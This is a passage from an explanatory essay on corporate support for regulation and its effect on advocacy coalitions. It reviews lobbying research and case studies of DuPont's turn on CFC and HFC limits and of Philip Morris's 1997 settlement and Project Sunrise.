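The example also assumes that a failed bill ends the matter. If advocates could try the strong bill first and fall back on the company's bill, moderates would expect a gain of 2.76 and strict groups 3.36. Both would do better than if they had to commit to one bill at the start, so the main reason for the split would disappear. A company that says its offer will expire, or a sponsor who says there will be no second chance, therefore puts a lot of pressure on the coalition, and advocates have good reason to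 ask whether the claim is true.

It also matters whether weaker bills are more likely to pass. Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz estimated the political positions of 1,007 bills in Congress, including many that never got a vote, and found that moderate proposals advanced more often than partisan ones. That gives the assumption some support, but a moderate bill isn't quite the same as a weak one, because a strict bill can also be bipartisan.

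### Do mixed coalitions win more often?

The political scientist Geoff Lorenz studied the positions that interest groups took on more than 4,700 bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014. Most bills die in committee, so Lorenz examined which ones committees chose to consider. He explains in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress* that committees were more likely to consider bills whose supporters came from many different industries and causes. Bills with large coalitions tended to do worse than bills with small ones, other things being equal, and supporters' campaign contributions made no detectable difference. Diverse support helped more when control of the government was divided between the parties.

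Lorenz suggests that committee chairs treat a varied coalition as a sign that a bill can survive the later stages, and that variety gives the bill's supporters access to more legislators. Lorenz also cites a book in which Robin Phinney argues that diversity makes a coalition's combined message more persuasive. This fits the idea that an unexpected ally helps more than another familiar one. But Lorenz's measure counts all kinds of variety. A coalition of farmers, hospitals and banks would score well even with no advocacy groups, so the result does not isolate the effect of a regulated company joining its critics. Groups may also prefer to endorse bills that already look viable.

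In *When Diversity Works*, Junk (2019) counts coalitions of business associations and nongovernmental organizations as diverse. The study analyzed 122 coalitions lobbying on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Diverse coalitions were significantly more successful than less diverse ones when many organizations were lobbying on an issue, but less successful when few were. Junk suggests that policymakers worry more about broad support when an issue is contentious, and that outside pressure gives unlike partners a reason to overcome their differences. When an issue draws little lobbying, the partners still struggle to work together and risk their reputations, but they gain less from the coalition.

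The least encouraging evidence for advocates seeking a corporate partner comes from federal rulemaking. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, examined comments that organizations co-signed on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies sometimes copy a comment's wording into a final rule, so Dwidar measured influence by how much language the two shared. Coalitions that combined different types of organization had more influence, but those dominated by business did not.

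In an earlier interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), Dwidar gave Sony working with the American Civil Liberties Union as an example of a diverse coalition, but reported no similar advantage for coalitions containing business interests. So variety seems to help, but having a business as a member does not by itself add influence. Businesses and unions also formed coalitions less often than other organizations, so there are fewer cases to judge them by. In legislatures, Cohen, Struthers and colleagues similarly found that letters of support from smaller, less politically active groups made a bill more likely to pass committee, particularly when the letters came from different kinds of organization.

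Dwidar also found that coalitions had more influence on rules that attracted little attention. This doesn't necessarily contradict Junk's result, because Junk studied when diversity helps a coalition in political disputes generally, while Dwidar studied when coalitions influence the text of agency rules, where technical detail matters more. A company's support may therefore be most useful as a political signal in a high-profile legislative fight, and as a source of expertise when an agency is writing the details with little public attention. None of these studies compares the same campaign with and without an insider firm.

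### Does a divided industry lose more often?

Many advocates assume that they gain when an industry's unity breaks. In *Interest group success in the European Union*, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) provide one of the few large tests of this assumption. They interviewed European Commission officials about 70 laws proposed between 2008 and 2010, which involved 112 disputed issues and 1,043 participants from outside government. For each issue, officials placed on a scale from 0 to 100 what each participant wanted, what the final law did, and what would have happened without a law. A participant's score was how much closer the final law was to what it wanted than the outcome without a law would have been, which is the same measure of gain as in the bargaining example.

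Business lost more often than many people would expect. About 65 percent of citizen groups gained from the final law and 12 percent lost, while 39 percent of business participants gained and 44 percent lost. For example, tire and car manufacturers opposed any cut in permitted tire noise, while environmental groups wanted a limit of 71 decibels for all car tires. The final limits of 70 to 74 decibels were about three-quarters of the way from the manufacturers' position to the environmental groups' position.

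Dür and colleagues then compared issues on which businesses largely agreed with issues that divided them. After adjusting for other differences, business scored about 29 points below citizen groups when it was united and about 21 points below when it was divided. The gap would have been larger on the divisive issues if a divided industry were easier to beat, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that unity hurts. Having more organizations on the same side did not reliably help either.

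This is evidence against the simple view that breaking an industry's unity wins laws. But the study compares different issues, so it does not show what happens when one company defects in the middle of a fight, and businesses may unite most firmly against the proposals that threaten them most. The Commission also tends to propose laws it expects to pass, whereas most bills in the US Congress fail. One opponent's defection could matter more in a system where opponents can easily block a bill. The study also covers only existing proposals, so it misses anything that business kept off the agenda.

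Conflict among outside groups made more difference than business unity. Business gained 9.6 points on average when outside groups mostly agreed, but lost 8.7 when they were far apart. On the 39 issues where no citizen groups lobbied, business gained 7.7. A company that persuades some advocates to accept a mild bill, and the rest to keep quiet, may therefore be creating the conditions in which business does best. For advocates, continuing to lobby may be more important than splitting the other side.

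### Do strict groups help the moderates?

Advocates sometimes hope that disagreement will help them, because a group demanding a very strict law makes a moderate proposal look reasonable. This would be a positive radical flank effect. Haines uses the term in *Radical Flank Effects* for the ways radicals affect moderates' reputation and effectiveness. The effect can also be harmful if the public comes to see the whole movement as extreme.

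In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested whether a radical group can increase support for a moderate one. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. In the climate experiment, everyone first read about a group called Climate Action Today. Some read that it wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, and others that it wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year. The researchers separately varied whether its members held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated their support for it.

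Violent tactics raised average support for the moderate group from 69.3 to 73.2. The moderate group seemed less radical by comparison, and participants identified with it more. A radical demand made no detectable difference to support for the moderate group in either experiment, but it reduced support for the group that made it. In the animal rights experiment, average support for that group was 4.46 when it wanted better farm conditions and less meat eating, and 2.53 when it wanted to end all human use of animals.

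Groups that hold out for a strict bill usually make radical demands but use ordinary tactics, such as writing letters and testifying at hearings. The experiments suggest that such demands alone will not make moderates more popular and may reduce support for the strict groups. That makes it more plausible that a company and its moderate allies could isolate the strict groups, but the experiments included no companies, bills or legislators. Participants also read about the two groups in quick succession, which Simpson and colleagues acknowledge may have encouraged them to contrast the two.

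Other experiments have had mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues report that a radical flank increased support for moderates in an experiment with 485 people in the United Kingdom, but only reduced support for the radicals in one with 455 people in the United States. In three experiments reported in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, extreme tactics reduced support for the cause itself, whereas Simpson and colleagues found no such reduction.

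Strict groups can still influence a negotiation without changing public opinion, by making the company's bill harder to pass. In the bargaining example, moderates prefer the company's bill only while its chance of passing is above 0.5. If the strict groups' opposition cut that chance from 0.6 to 0.4 and left the strong bill's chance at 0.3, moderates would go back to the strong bill. But a public fight among advocates could make legislators wary of both bills.

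## What happened when DuPont broke with the makers of ozone-depleting chemicals?

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. They do not burn, have low toxicity and were cheap to make, so by the 1970s manufacturers were using them in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where they break down and release chlorine. The chlorine turns ozone into oxygen and survives the reaction, so a single atom can destroy large numbers of ozone molecules. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and damages crops.

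DuPont, the largest producer, opposed limits on CFCs for most of the next twelve years and then supported them. Environmental groups asked for limits both before and after DuPont changed its position, so this is one of the clearer cases of the effect a company's support can have.

### Resistance after 1974

In the mid-1970s, DuPont had more than half of CFC manufacturing capacity in the United States and nearly a quarter worldwide, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). DuPont promised to stop making the chemicals if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment, and it helped pay for research. But it urged Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results, and a spokesman estimated that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans.

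Consumer companies and state governments acted before federal agencies did. Oregon banned CFCs in aerosols, legislators in a dozen states introduced bills, and in 1975 Johnson Wax, which made household products, announced it would stop using CFCs as propellants. Other companies followed, and then federal agencies phased out nonessential aerosol uses. This left American CFC producers with more factories than they needed, and for more than a decade CFC prices did not rise in real terms. European governments rejected the American approach, so European producers kept selling CFCs to aerosol makers. By one estimate, American producers lost 20 percent of the world market because of the aerosol ban.

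In 1980 the EPA proposed to extend the limits to other uses and eventually ban CFCs. DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a trade association of producers and users, to resist the plan. The threat of regulation soon faded anyway. Reports by the National Academy of Sciences put the likely ozone loss at 2 to 4 percent, down from 10 to 15 percent, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. DuPont then stopped funding its search for substitutes. Falkner reports in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that the company had spent about $70 million on that search in the second half of the 1970s.

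### From a cap to a phase-out

In 1985 British scientists reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring. Nobody had predicted a loss so large or so fast, and scientists disagreed about whether industrial chlorine was the cause. In the spring of 1986, before they had agreed, David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, warned that immediate cuts were necessary. EPA officials said that only an immediate 85 percent cut in production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere.

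That June, DuPont scientists Joe Steed and Mack McFarland examined what would happen if production kept growing, and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Steed and Kevin Fay, the Alliance's director, also believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless industry acted first. In September, DuPont announced its support for an international agreement to limit worldwide CFC emissions. It still saw no immediate hazard in current emissions but was concerned about further growth. It estimated that, with the right incentives, producers could introduce substitutes in volume in roughly five years. Peter Montague reported in a newsletter that December that a spokesman had given the Antarctic ozone hole as one reason for the change, although DuPont's formal statement did not mention the hole.

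A year later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. It called for a freeze at 1986 levels, a 20 percent cut by mid-1994 and another 30 percent by mid-1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. This was more than DuPont had asked for. As negotiators reached agreement, a DuPont spokeswoman said there was no need for treaty-imposed cuts, the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* reported, and the Alliance warned that even a freeze would cost the United States $1 billion. DuPont nevertheless supported the finished treaty. The likely alternative was a faster American phase-out that would not bind its European competitors, and DuPont had already lost sales to them once under rules that applied only in the United States.

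On March 4, 1988, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to American senators that the evidence did not point to a need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions". *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by Greenpeace, quotes the letter. On March 15, NASA's Ozone Trends Panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent, and by up to 6 percent in winter. McFarland was the only panel member from industry, and he and Steed recommended that DuPont curtail production. On March 24, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

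### What DuPont stood to gain

CFC-11 and CFC-12, the most widely used CFCs, earned thin profits, and DuPont had to give its large customers substantial discounts. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the substitutes were likely to sell for five to ten times as much. Making them required difficult chemistry and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies could compete. Appliance makers could afford the higher price because refrigerant was a small part of a refrigerator's cost. But no customer would pay more for substitutes while CFCs were still available, so the market for them depended on governments restricting CFCs.

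If the substitutes sold for five times the price of CFCs, DuPont could match its old revenue with a fifth of the volume, and at ten times the price it would need only a tenth. In 1987 its spokeswoman gave a lower range of two to five times the price. At twice the price, DuPont would have had to sell half its old volume. Matching its old revenue would not necessarily have matched its old profit, because the substitutes cost more to make.

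DuPont said that it followed the science. Joseph Glas, who ran the division that made CFCs, told the New York Times that the decision "felt good", and *Making of the Ozone Hole* (Abbotts, 1990) recounts that Glas's children were delighted. Another DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. That may well be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that managers did not need to discuss them, because the company had already turned toward substitutes in 1986. Mostafa Tolba, who led the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), believed that chemical companies supported the treaty because the patents on CFCs had expired and they wanted new products to sell. DuPont officials said that patents had played no part. Maxwell and Briscoe relied on those officials for some of their information, so their study is not an independent check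 on the denial.

Profit alone does not explain when DuPont changed its position. The company had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s, and CFC profits were already poor, so it could have asked for regulation in 1981. Instead it cut its research. It changed its position only when strict American rules again looked likely, and even then it asked for much less than environmental groups did. Falkner calls the treaty a second-best solution for producers that had fought regulation for more than ten years.

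By this account, DuPont supported regulation in 1986 at least partly to avoid a stricter rule. Its investments then gave it a reason to want regulation. It committed over $30 million to substitutes in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, and it could recover the money only if customers gave up CFCs. In 1991 its executives urged the EPA to speed up the CFC timetable. The pressure on DuPont never eased long enough to show whether it would return to opposition, and by the early 1990s a reversal would have hurt its own investments.

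### Who broke the industry front?

Falkner writes that DuPont "single-handedly destroyed" the united corporate front with its 1986 announcement. Maxwell and Briscoe describe a more cooperative process, in which DuPont officials worked through the Alliance to win over the companies that used CFCs, and DuPont waited to announce its change of position until the Alliance had announced its own. Steed also tried to persuade other producers through the chemical manufacturers' association.

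The order of events supports Maxwell and Briscoe, because DuPont waited for its trade association to move and so did not break with it. But DuPont had helped to found the Alliance and led the industry politically, so it may well have been the main reason the Alliance changed its position. The split in 1986 was mostly between American and European producers. The Europeans suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough in substitutes. They came to accept limits on production, but only if those limits allowed some growth, and the French producer Atochem opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended.

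In March 1988 DuPont announced on its own that it would withdraw from CFCs. Its customers had been its political allies for more than a decade, and they owned billions of dollars' worth of equipment that needed the chemicals. All 8.2 million refrigerators and freezers made in the United States the year before had used CFCs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, and a spokeswoman for appliance makers wanted assurance that substitutes would be available in commercial quantities. DuPont's vice president for external affairs had argued inside the company that another producer would announce a withdrawal if DuPont did not, and he wanted DuPont to get the credit. An executive at ICI, a large British producer, played down the move, saying it had been clear for some time that CFCs would eventually disappear.

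Hoechst, Germany's biggest CFC producer, endorsed an eventual phase-out in December 1988, after a parliamentary commission called for a 95 percent cut. In April 1989 it set a deadline of 1995, five years ahead of DuPont's. Producers had meanwhile begun to cooperate again. Thirteen of them jointly tested CFC substitutes for toxicity and environmental effects. The large producers soon reunited around a shared interest in protecting those substitutes from regulation, much as oil and gas companies later did around a new position on methane.

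Many CFC customers did not switch to the chemical industry's substitutes. European aerosol makers chose hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than those substitutes and did not harm the ozone layer. Electronics companies such as AT&T and Nortel found other ways to clean circuit boards or changed their manufacturing so that the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113, the solvent they had used, fell by more than half between 1988 and 1992. CFC-113 had been the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business, and DuPont had planned to sell those customers a replacement. DuPont had helped make the end of CFCs look certain, and some customers responded by leaving. The environmental manager of one electronics company explained that a change was coming sooner or later and that the company preferred to move at its own pace.

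### Environmental groups praised DuPont and asked for more

Environmentalists and officials praised the 1988 announcement. Lee Thomas, who led the EPA, said it showed that substitutes could be available in the near future. DuPont's statements about substitutes helped campaigners because the company was best placed to know. Once industry had conceded in 1986 that it could develop substitutes within about five years, it was hard to argue that a phase-out was impossible. The EPA and environmental groups pressed for a phase-out within ten years, while DuPont wanted 20 to 30. DuPont had said its five-year estimate depended on the right incentives, but a strict deadline would clearly provide one.

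Environmental groups also urged Congress to tax the extra profits that producers could make from the restrictions, and around 1990 Congress did. When a rule cuts the supply of a chemical faster than customers can stop using it, the price rises, and companies that may still sell it earn more without doing anything new. EPA's *The Accelerated Phaseout of Class I Ozone-Depleting Substances* explains that American producers and importers needed government allowances, which they could trade. With supply restricted this way, a large producer could expect a windfall.

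The longer fight was over hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone than CFCs but still contain chlorine. DuPont hoped to meet as much as 40 percent of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs. The 1987 Montreal Protocol did not regulate HCFCs, and environmental groups proposed banning many of them.

DuPont made a serious argument against a ban on HCFCs. It told Congress in 1990 that refrigerator and air-conditioner makers could not get enough of any other CFC substitute in the near term. DuPont argued that even the possibility of a ban would discourage companies from investing in HCFCs. Customers would then keep using CFCs for longer, and more chlorine would reach the stratosphere than if HCFCs had remained legal.

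Congress adopted limits anyway in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, including an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used substitute then in production. Legal Planet's *Setback for EPA in Regulating Gases with High Global Warming Potential* (2017) notes that the law also included Section 612, a separate provision to help ensure that replacements did not cause other health or environmental problems. By 1991 DuPont accepted regulation of the most damaging HCFCs. The delay the company had predicted does not seem to have happened, at least overall. That year a UNEP panel expected CFC consumption to fall to half its 1986 level by 1992, three years ahead of the treaty's schedule. But the HCFC ban was still far off, so this was a weak test of DuPont's argument.

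Comparing what DuPont wanted with what governments adopted shows where it got its way:

| Decision | DuPont's position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Limit emissions growth; no cuts needed yet | Freeze, then a 50 percent cut in CFCs by 1999 |
| US Congress, around 1990 | No ban on HCFCs | Windfall tax on CFCs; limits on HCFCs |
| London, 1990 | CFC phase-out by 2000; keep HCFCs available | CFC phase-out by 2000; HCFCs to end by 2040, or 2020 if possible, but only as a voluntary goal |
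| Copenhagen, 1992 | A long life for HCFCs | CFC phase-out by 1996; HCFC phase-out by 2020, with some uses until 2030 |
| Vienna, 1995 | A long life for HCFCs | HCFC phase-out by 2020, plus ten years of supplies for existing equipment |

DuPont had the most influence where producers in other countries shared its interests. In London, the European Community wanted to end CFCs by 1997, but the United States and Japan preferred 2000, which became the agreed date. DuPont had also doubted that 1997 was feasible. On HCFCs, Falkner judges that DuPont and Elf Atochem, as the French company was by then called, won a largely industry-friendly result in Copenhagen. Environmental groups criticized the HCFC terms at all three revisions. They had more success with methyl chloroform, a solvent. The London meeting added it to the treaty despite lobbying by the chemical industry, partly because electronics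 companies had shown that they could do without it.

### Greenpeace's campaign against DuPont

Greenpeace never treated DuPont as an ally. It accused the company of denying the problem, delaying regulation, dominating the market for replacements and dumping old products on poorer countries. As evidence of dumping, it cited a 1992 newspaper advertisement in which DuPont promised to stop selling CFCs as soon as possible, but only in the United States and other developed countries. It also quoted Glas, the executive who had been pleased with the phase-out, as seeing "a tremendous market potential" in replacing CFCs.

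Heckert's letter and DuPont's lobbying for HCFCs are good evidence for the charge of delay. But the case study is one-sided, because it leaves out the phase-out announcement that came between the letter and DuPont's plans for the substitutes market.

Greenpeace also disputed the claim that refrigeration needed the chemical industry's substitutes. In 1992 it arranged for DKK Scharfenstein, a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer, to build ten refrigerators that used hydrocarbons, and it publicized the design to help sell it. Germany's main manufacturers opposed the technology at first but then adopted it, and by 1996 hydrocarbon systems had 90 percent of the German household market. The design failed in North America, where safety rules kept it out and manufacturers had already chosen other chemicals. Large commercial systems everywhere continued to rely on HCFCs and hydrofluorocarbons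 (HFCs). Still, because of the German refrigerators, campaigners no longer had to rely entirely on chemical producers for evidence of what was feasible.

Environmental groups' tactics toward companies varied. In April 1988 food-packaging makers announced they would give up CFCs, and their spokesman described friendly talks with groups that "were supposed to be considered adversaries". In the summer of 1989 Greenpeace activists climbed cranes at Hoechst's factory in Frankfurt.

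But the groups' demands on HCFCs were similar. Greenpeace called for a much faster phase-out in 1996, and in NRDC's *EPA’s Rules on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals Miss the Mark* (2014), Doniger was still criticizing the EPA for ending HCFC-22 too slowly. Neither Falkner nor Maxwell and Briscoe describe groups backing rival proposals or campaigning against one another, but they focus on companies and may have missed private quarrels. On the available evidence, the advocates' coalition did not fragment, nor was it absorbed, because it kept asking for things that DuPont opposed.

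### How much was owed to DuPont?

Falkner gives companies a lot of credit for the phase-out. He argues that corporate decisions changed the debate after 1987 more than any political or scientific development did, and that DuPont's 1988 announcement was the key event. He points out that the Ozone Trends Panel's report did not oblige DuPont to act, and that most companies that used CFCs responded to the same findings by defending the 50 percent cut. The European Community and the United States endorsed a full phase-out in March 1989, a year after DuPont did.

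That sequence is suggestive, but environmental groups and the EPA had wanted a full phase-out before DuPont accepted one. In February 1988 NRDC was already telling companies to plan for bigger cuts. The findings that persuaded DuPont were also available to governments, which would probably have tightened the treaty eventually. DuPont's announcement made tightening the treaty easier by removing the largest producer from the opposition, and may have brought the phase-out forward by a few years.

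The threat of American rules probably explains DuPont's first change of position better than its poor CFC profits or promising substitutes do. Between 1981 and 1985 the company had both the poor profits and some promising substitutes, but it faced no serious threat of regulation and did not support it. In 1986 the threat returned, and DuPont changed sides within months. The ozone hole and the groups that publicized it were largely responsible for that threat, so campaigners had helped bring about DuPont's support for regulation.

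DuPont's support also did not settle American policy. In June 1987, nine months after the announcement, the State Department official Richard Benedick wrote in *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* that a White House-level meeting had failed to resolve "deep agency divisions" over the American negotiating position. Officials who wanted a strong treaty still had to persuade others in their own government, even though the largest producer had already publicly supported a cap.

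When governments signed the treaty in September 1987, the ozone hole had already created political pressure, but they did not yet have proof that chlorine caused it. Aircraft measurements supplied strong evidence soon afterward, and the findings made after the signing helped governments justify each new set of cuts.

The treaty's design let governments act on those findings. Expert panels reviewed the science and the available technology, and governments used these reviews to propose changes. According to UNEP's *Final Report*, Tolba told delegates in 1989 that the panels' most important conclusion was that governments must strengthen the treaty. The treaty also let countries go further than it required. The United States moved its CFC deadline up to the end of 1995, and the European Community also set a 1995 deadline. Environmental groups could therefore accept a 50 percent cut in 1987 without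 giving up on a full phase-out. The Montreal Protocol offered a good chance of strengthening a weak law later, which was enough to keep moderate and strict groups together in the bargaining example.

DuPont's position had moved so far that its 1994 deadline for ending CFC production put it ahead of some of its customers and, briefly, of the American government. American carmakers had not prepared for the deadline, and 140 million cars on the road had air conditioners that needed CFCs. The government asked DuPont to keep producing for another year, an embarrassing request that environmentalists criticized.

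### HFCs and the lawsuits of 2026

HFCs, the other main group of substitutes, contain no chlorine and so do not destroy ozone, but many of them are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 their use was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year, mainly because they were replacing CFCs and HCFCs, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). *10 Years After Kigali*, by Kaur, Doniger and colleagues (2026), recounts that in 2008 NRDC was among the first to propose limiting HFCs under the Montreal Protocol.

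DuPont also supported limits on HFCs, and again it had replacements to sell. In *The Montreal Protocol and Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs)*, a 2013 presentation, McFarland endorsed an amendment to phase down HFCs and promoted DuPont's new refrigerants. One would cut the warming potential of the gas in car air conditioners by 99.7 percent. Governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. It requires developed countries to cut HFCs by 85 percent by 2036. Most developing countries have until 2045 to cut them by 80 percent, and a smaller group has until 2047 to cut them by 85 percent.

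In the United States, environmental groups and chemical companies became regular allies. When a court struck down EPA limits on HFCs in 2017, NRDC's *Court Strikes Down Sensible Limits of Super-Pollutant HFCs* noted that Honeywell and Chemours, a DuPont spinoff, had joined NRDC in defending them. Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act of 2020, which authorized a national phase-down of HFCs. Its supporters ranged from environmental groups to the Chamber of Commerce, according to NRDC (2021). The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment by a large majority in 2022.

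In May 2026 the Trump administration delayed deadlines for supermarkets and other businesses to buy refrigeration equipment that uses less harmful gases. Five industry groups sued in June to overturn the delay. One was the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, which DuPont helped found under another name in 1980 to fight CFC rules. The Alliance and a manufacturers' institute argued that companies had invested heavily to meet the original deadlines and could not recover the cost, according to Cheuk (2026), in *Industry groups ask DC Circuit to fast-track lawsuit over HFC rollback*. NRDC filed its own suit in July and described it as "joining industry". Eighteen states, Washington, D.C., and New York City also sued, according to SEJ's *States, NYC Sue EPA For Relaxing Climate Rule Over Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026).

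The manufacturers' support looks genuine, since they have already paid to comply. But the industry is not unanimous. McKenna (2026) reported in November, in *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*, that Alta Refrigeration, a Georgia manufacturer, is suing because it thinks the EPA did not relax the rules enough.

The AIM Act itself remains in force. In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a refrigerants company's challenge to it, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law*. Worldwide HFC consumption peaked in 2023, and 176 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment by November 2026, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported. In August the two industry groups asked the federal appeals court for a schedule that would allow arguments over the American delay by December 2026 and a ruling as early as 2027.

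## Did Philip Morris divide health groups by supporting tobacco regulation?

American tobacco control groups argued in public for years about a bill that Philip Morris supported, whereas environmental groups kept making the same demands after DuPont changed sides. Company documents show that Philip Morris had planned to divide the health groups. But those groups had already split badly in 1997, when the major cigarette makers jointly offered a deal, three years before Philip Morris called for federal regulation.

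### The 1997 settlement

Mississippi sued the tobacco companies in 1994 to recover what it had spent treating poor patients for smoking-related illnesses, and by the end of 1997, 40 more states had sued. The companies feared unlimited damages and began secret talks with several state attorneys general. On June 20, 1997, the two sides announced a proposed national settlement. As Bloch, Daynard and Roemer (1998) describe it, the companies would pay large sums and accept new health measures, and Congress would give them sweeping protection from lawsuits. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would also get limited authority over tobacco.

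Matthew Myers, a lawyer at the group now called the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, had joined the talks as an adviser to the attorneys general. Multinational Monitor reported that colleagues had begged him to stay out. On April 3 he met the chief executives of Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds at a hotel in Virginia. In *Smoke in their eyes*, a review of a book about the dispute, Shatenstein writes that many former allies felt betrayed because Myers had decided to go on his own.

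In Frontline's *Matthew Myers*, Myers defended his decision to attend the talks. He had expected them to collapse in an afternoon. He also believed that politicians would reach some compromise with the industry whether health groups liked it or not, and that groups that only said no would have no influence over it. He told the heads of several large health organizations about the meetings almost at once, and they hoped he would keep attending while they decided who else should go. He called tobacco executives "the greatest mass murderers in the history of mankind", but did not think policy should be based on his contempt for them.

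Supporters of the settlement pointed out that the industry had lost only one case in nearly forty years of lawsuits. They thought the deal would bring changes that no court was likely to order.

Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, was a leading opponent. In Multinational Monitor's *What's Good for Tobacco is Bad for Public Health* (1998), he said that health groups had agreed in October 1996 not to make a deal with the industry, and that anything that helped tobacco companies in the long run would hurt public health. He also preferred to fight locally, because volunteers could often beat the industry in a town or county, where extra spending soon stopped helping it, but in Congress the richer side had a large advantage.

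Glantz wanted to settle the state lawsuits one at a time and ask for a little more in each. Mississippi's settlement entitled it to any better terms that later states won, so when Florida got rid of tobacco billboards, Mississippi's came down too. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota settled for a total of $36 billion between July 1997 and May 1998, and none gave the industry protection from other lawsuits. This is good evidence that advocates could get a lot without granting immunity, although the companies may have settled more readily while they still hoped Congress would grant it.

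By late 1997 there were two rival coalitions. Myers's group organized ENACT, which included the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and the American Medical Association. ENACT was willing to consider some legal protection for the industry in exchange for a strong law. The other coalition, Save Lives, Not Tobacco, grew to more than 350 mostly state and local organizations and refused any protection. The American Lung Association was the only large national health charity that clearly agreed with it. In February 1998 a former surgeon general, C. Everett Koop, and a former head of the FDA, David Kessler, held a press conference to show a united front against legal protections. Leaders of five ENACT members surprised them by releasing a letter that accepted limited protections.

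A Senate bill sponsored by John McCain then strengthened the settlement's health measures and offered the companies less protection. The companies turned against it and spent $40 million on advertising. Senators amended the bill to remove the protections. In June 1998, 57 senators voted to bring it to a final vote, three fewer than it needed.

It is hard to say how much the split contributed to this defeat. Michael Pertschuk, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission and author of the book Shatenstein reviewed, blamed Glantz and his followers. Glantz said distrust over immunity had kept health groups from uniting even after the bill improved. Bloch and colleagues mainly blame Congress and the industry's money, but call the split "a distinctly negative factor". They were not neutral, since Bloch held a position in Save Lives and Daynard had represented people suing tobacco companies. The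 bill fell only three votes short, so a united campaign might have changed the result, but several of the amendments that attracted votes also had supporters who hoped to kill the bill.

One small manufacturer, Liggett, had broken with the industry in March 1997 by settling separately with 22 states and admitting that smoking is addictive and causes cancer. But the offer that divided advocates came from the major manufacturers, which negotiated together. Advocates had to choose between a national law and the right to sue. The groups that chose differently had also disagreed before. Until the late 1980s, according to Bloch and colleagues, medical organizations concentrated on research and helping people quit, while grassroots groups worked for new laws, and the two camps were hostile to each other.

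### Project Sunrise

Philip Morris had started planning to divide its opponents before the settlement talks began. In 1995 it launched Project Sunrise, a plan to keep smoking and the company socially acceptable, which it expected to continue until 2006. TobaccoTactics' *Project Sunrise* summarizes McDaniel, Smith and Malone's analysis of about 600 internal documents that lawsuits had made public. In 1996 the company's planners attributed their opponents' strength to funding, credibility and unity. They proposed to "drive a wedge between various anti groups".

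Joshua Slavitt, the company's policy issues director, explained how to do this. Philip Morris would study the groups, rank them from moderate to extreme, and build relationships with the moderates. Slavitt thought keeping cigarettes away from children was the most promising subject, because Philip Morris could advertise the partnership if a group agreed to work with it, or ask what the group was really trying to achieve if it refused. He also wanted to reduce the groups' funding and make the more extreme ones look like prohibitionists.

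The documents never define a "moderate" group. McDaniel, Smith and Malone infer that the company meant groups that had narrow aims, such as educating children, and did not campaign against the industry itself.

There is plenty of evidence that Philip Morris carried out the research. From 1997 to 1999, its consultants investigated tobacco control groups' leaders, budgets and priorities, and the company put the results in a searchable database. Its attempts to build relationships had mixed results. In 1998 the national office of 4-H, a youth organization, accepted the company's funding for an anti-smoking program, but many state and local clubs refused to take part after tobacco control groups objected. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a major funder of tobacco control, refused to meet the company. The three researchers found only limited evidence that Philip Morris tried to cut its opponents'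 funding, and apparently no newspaper published the articles it had drafted about their alleged extremism.

The last documents that mention Project Sunrise by name date from 2000. The company may have dropped the project, or executives may have written less down because they knew the public could now read their papers. The documents predate Philip Morris's negotiations with a health group over FDA regulation. They show the company wanted to divide its opponents and made some attempts, but they do not show that it supported regulation for that purpose.

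### Why Philip Morris wanted the FDA to regulate it

In 1996 the FDA claimed authority over cigarettes as devices for delivering a drug, nicotine. Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the agency this power. Philip Morris had announced its support for some form of regulation a few weeks before the ruling, so it was asking Congress for regulation while still challenging the FDA's authority in court.

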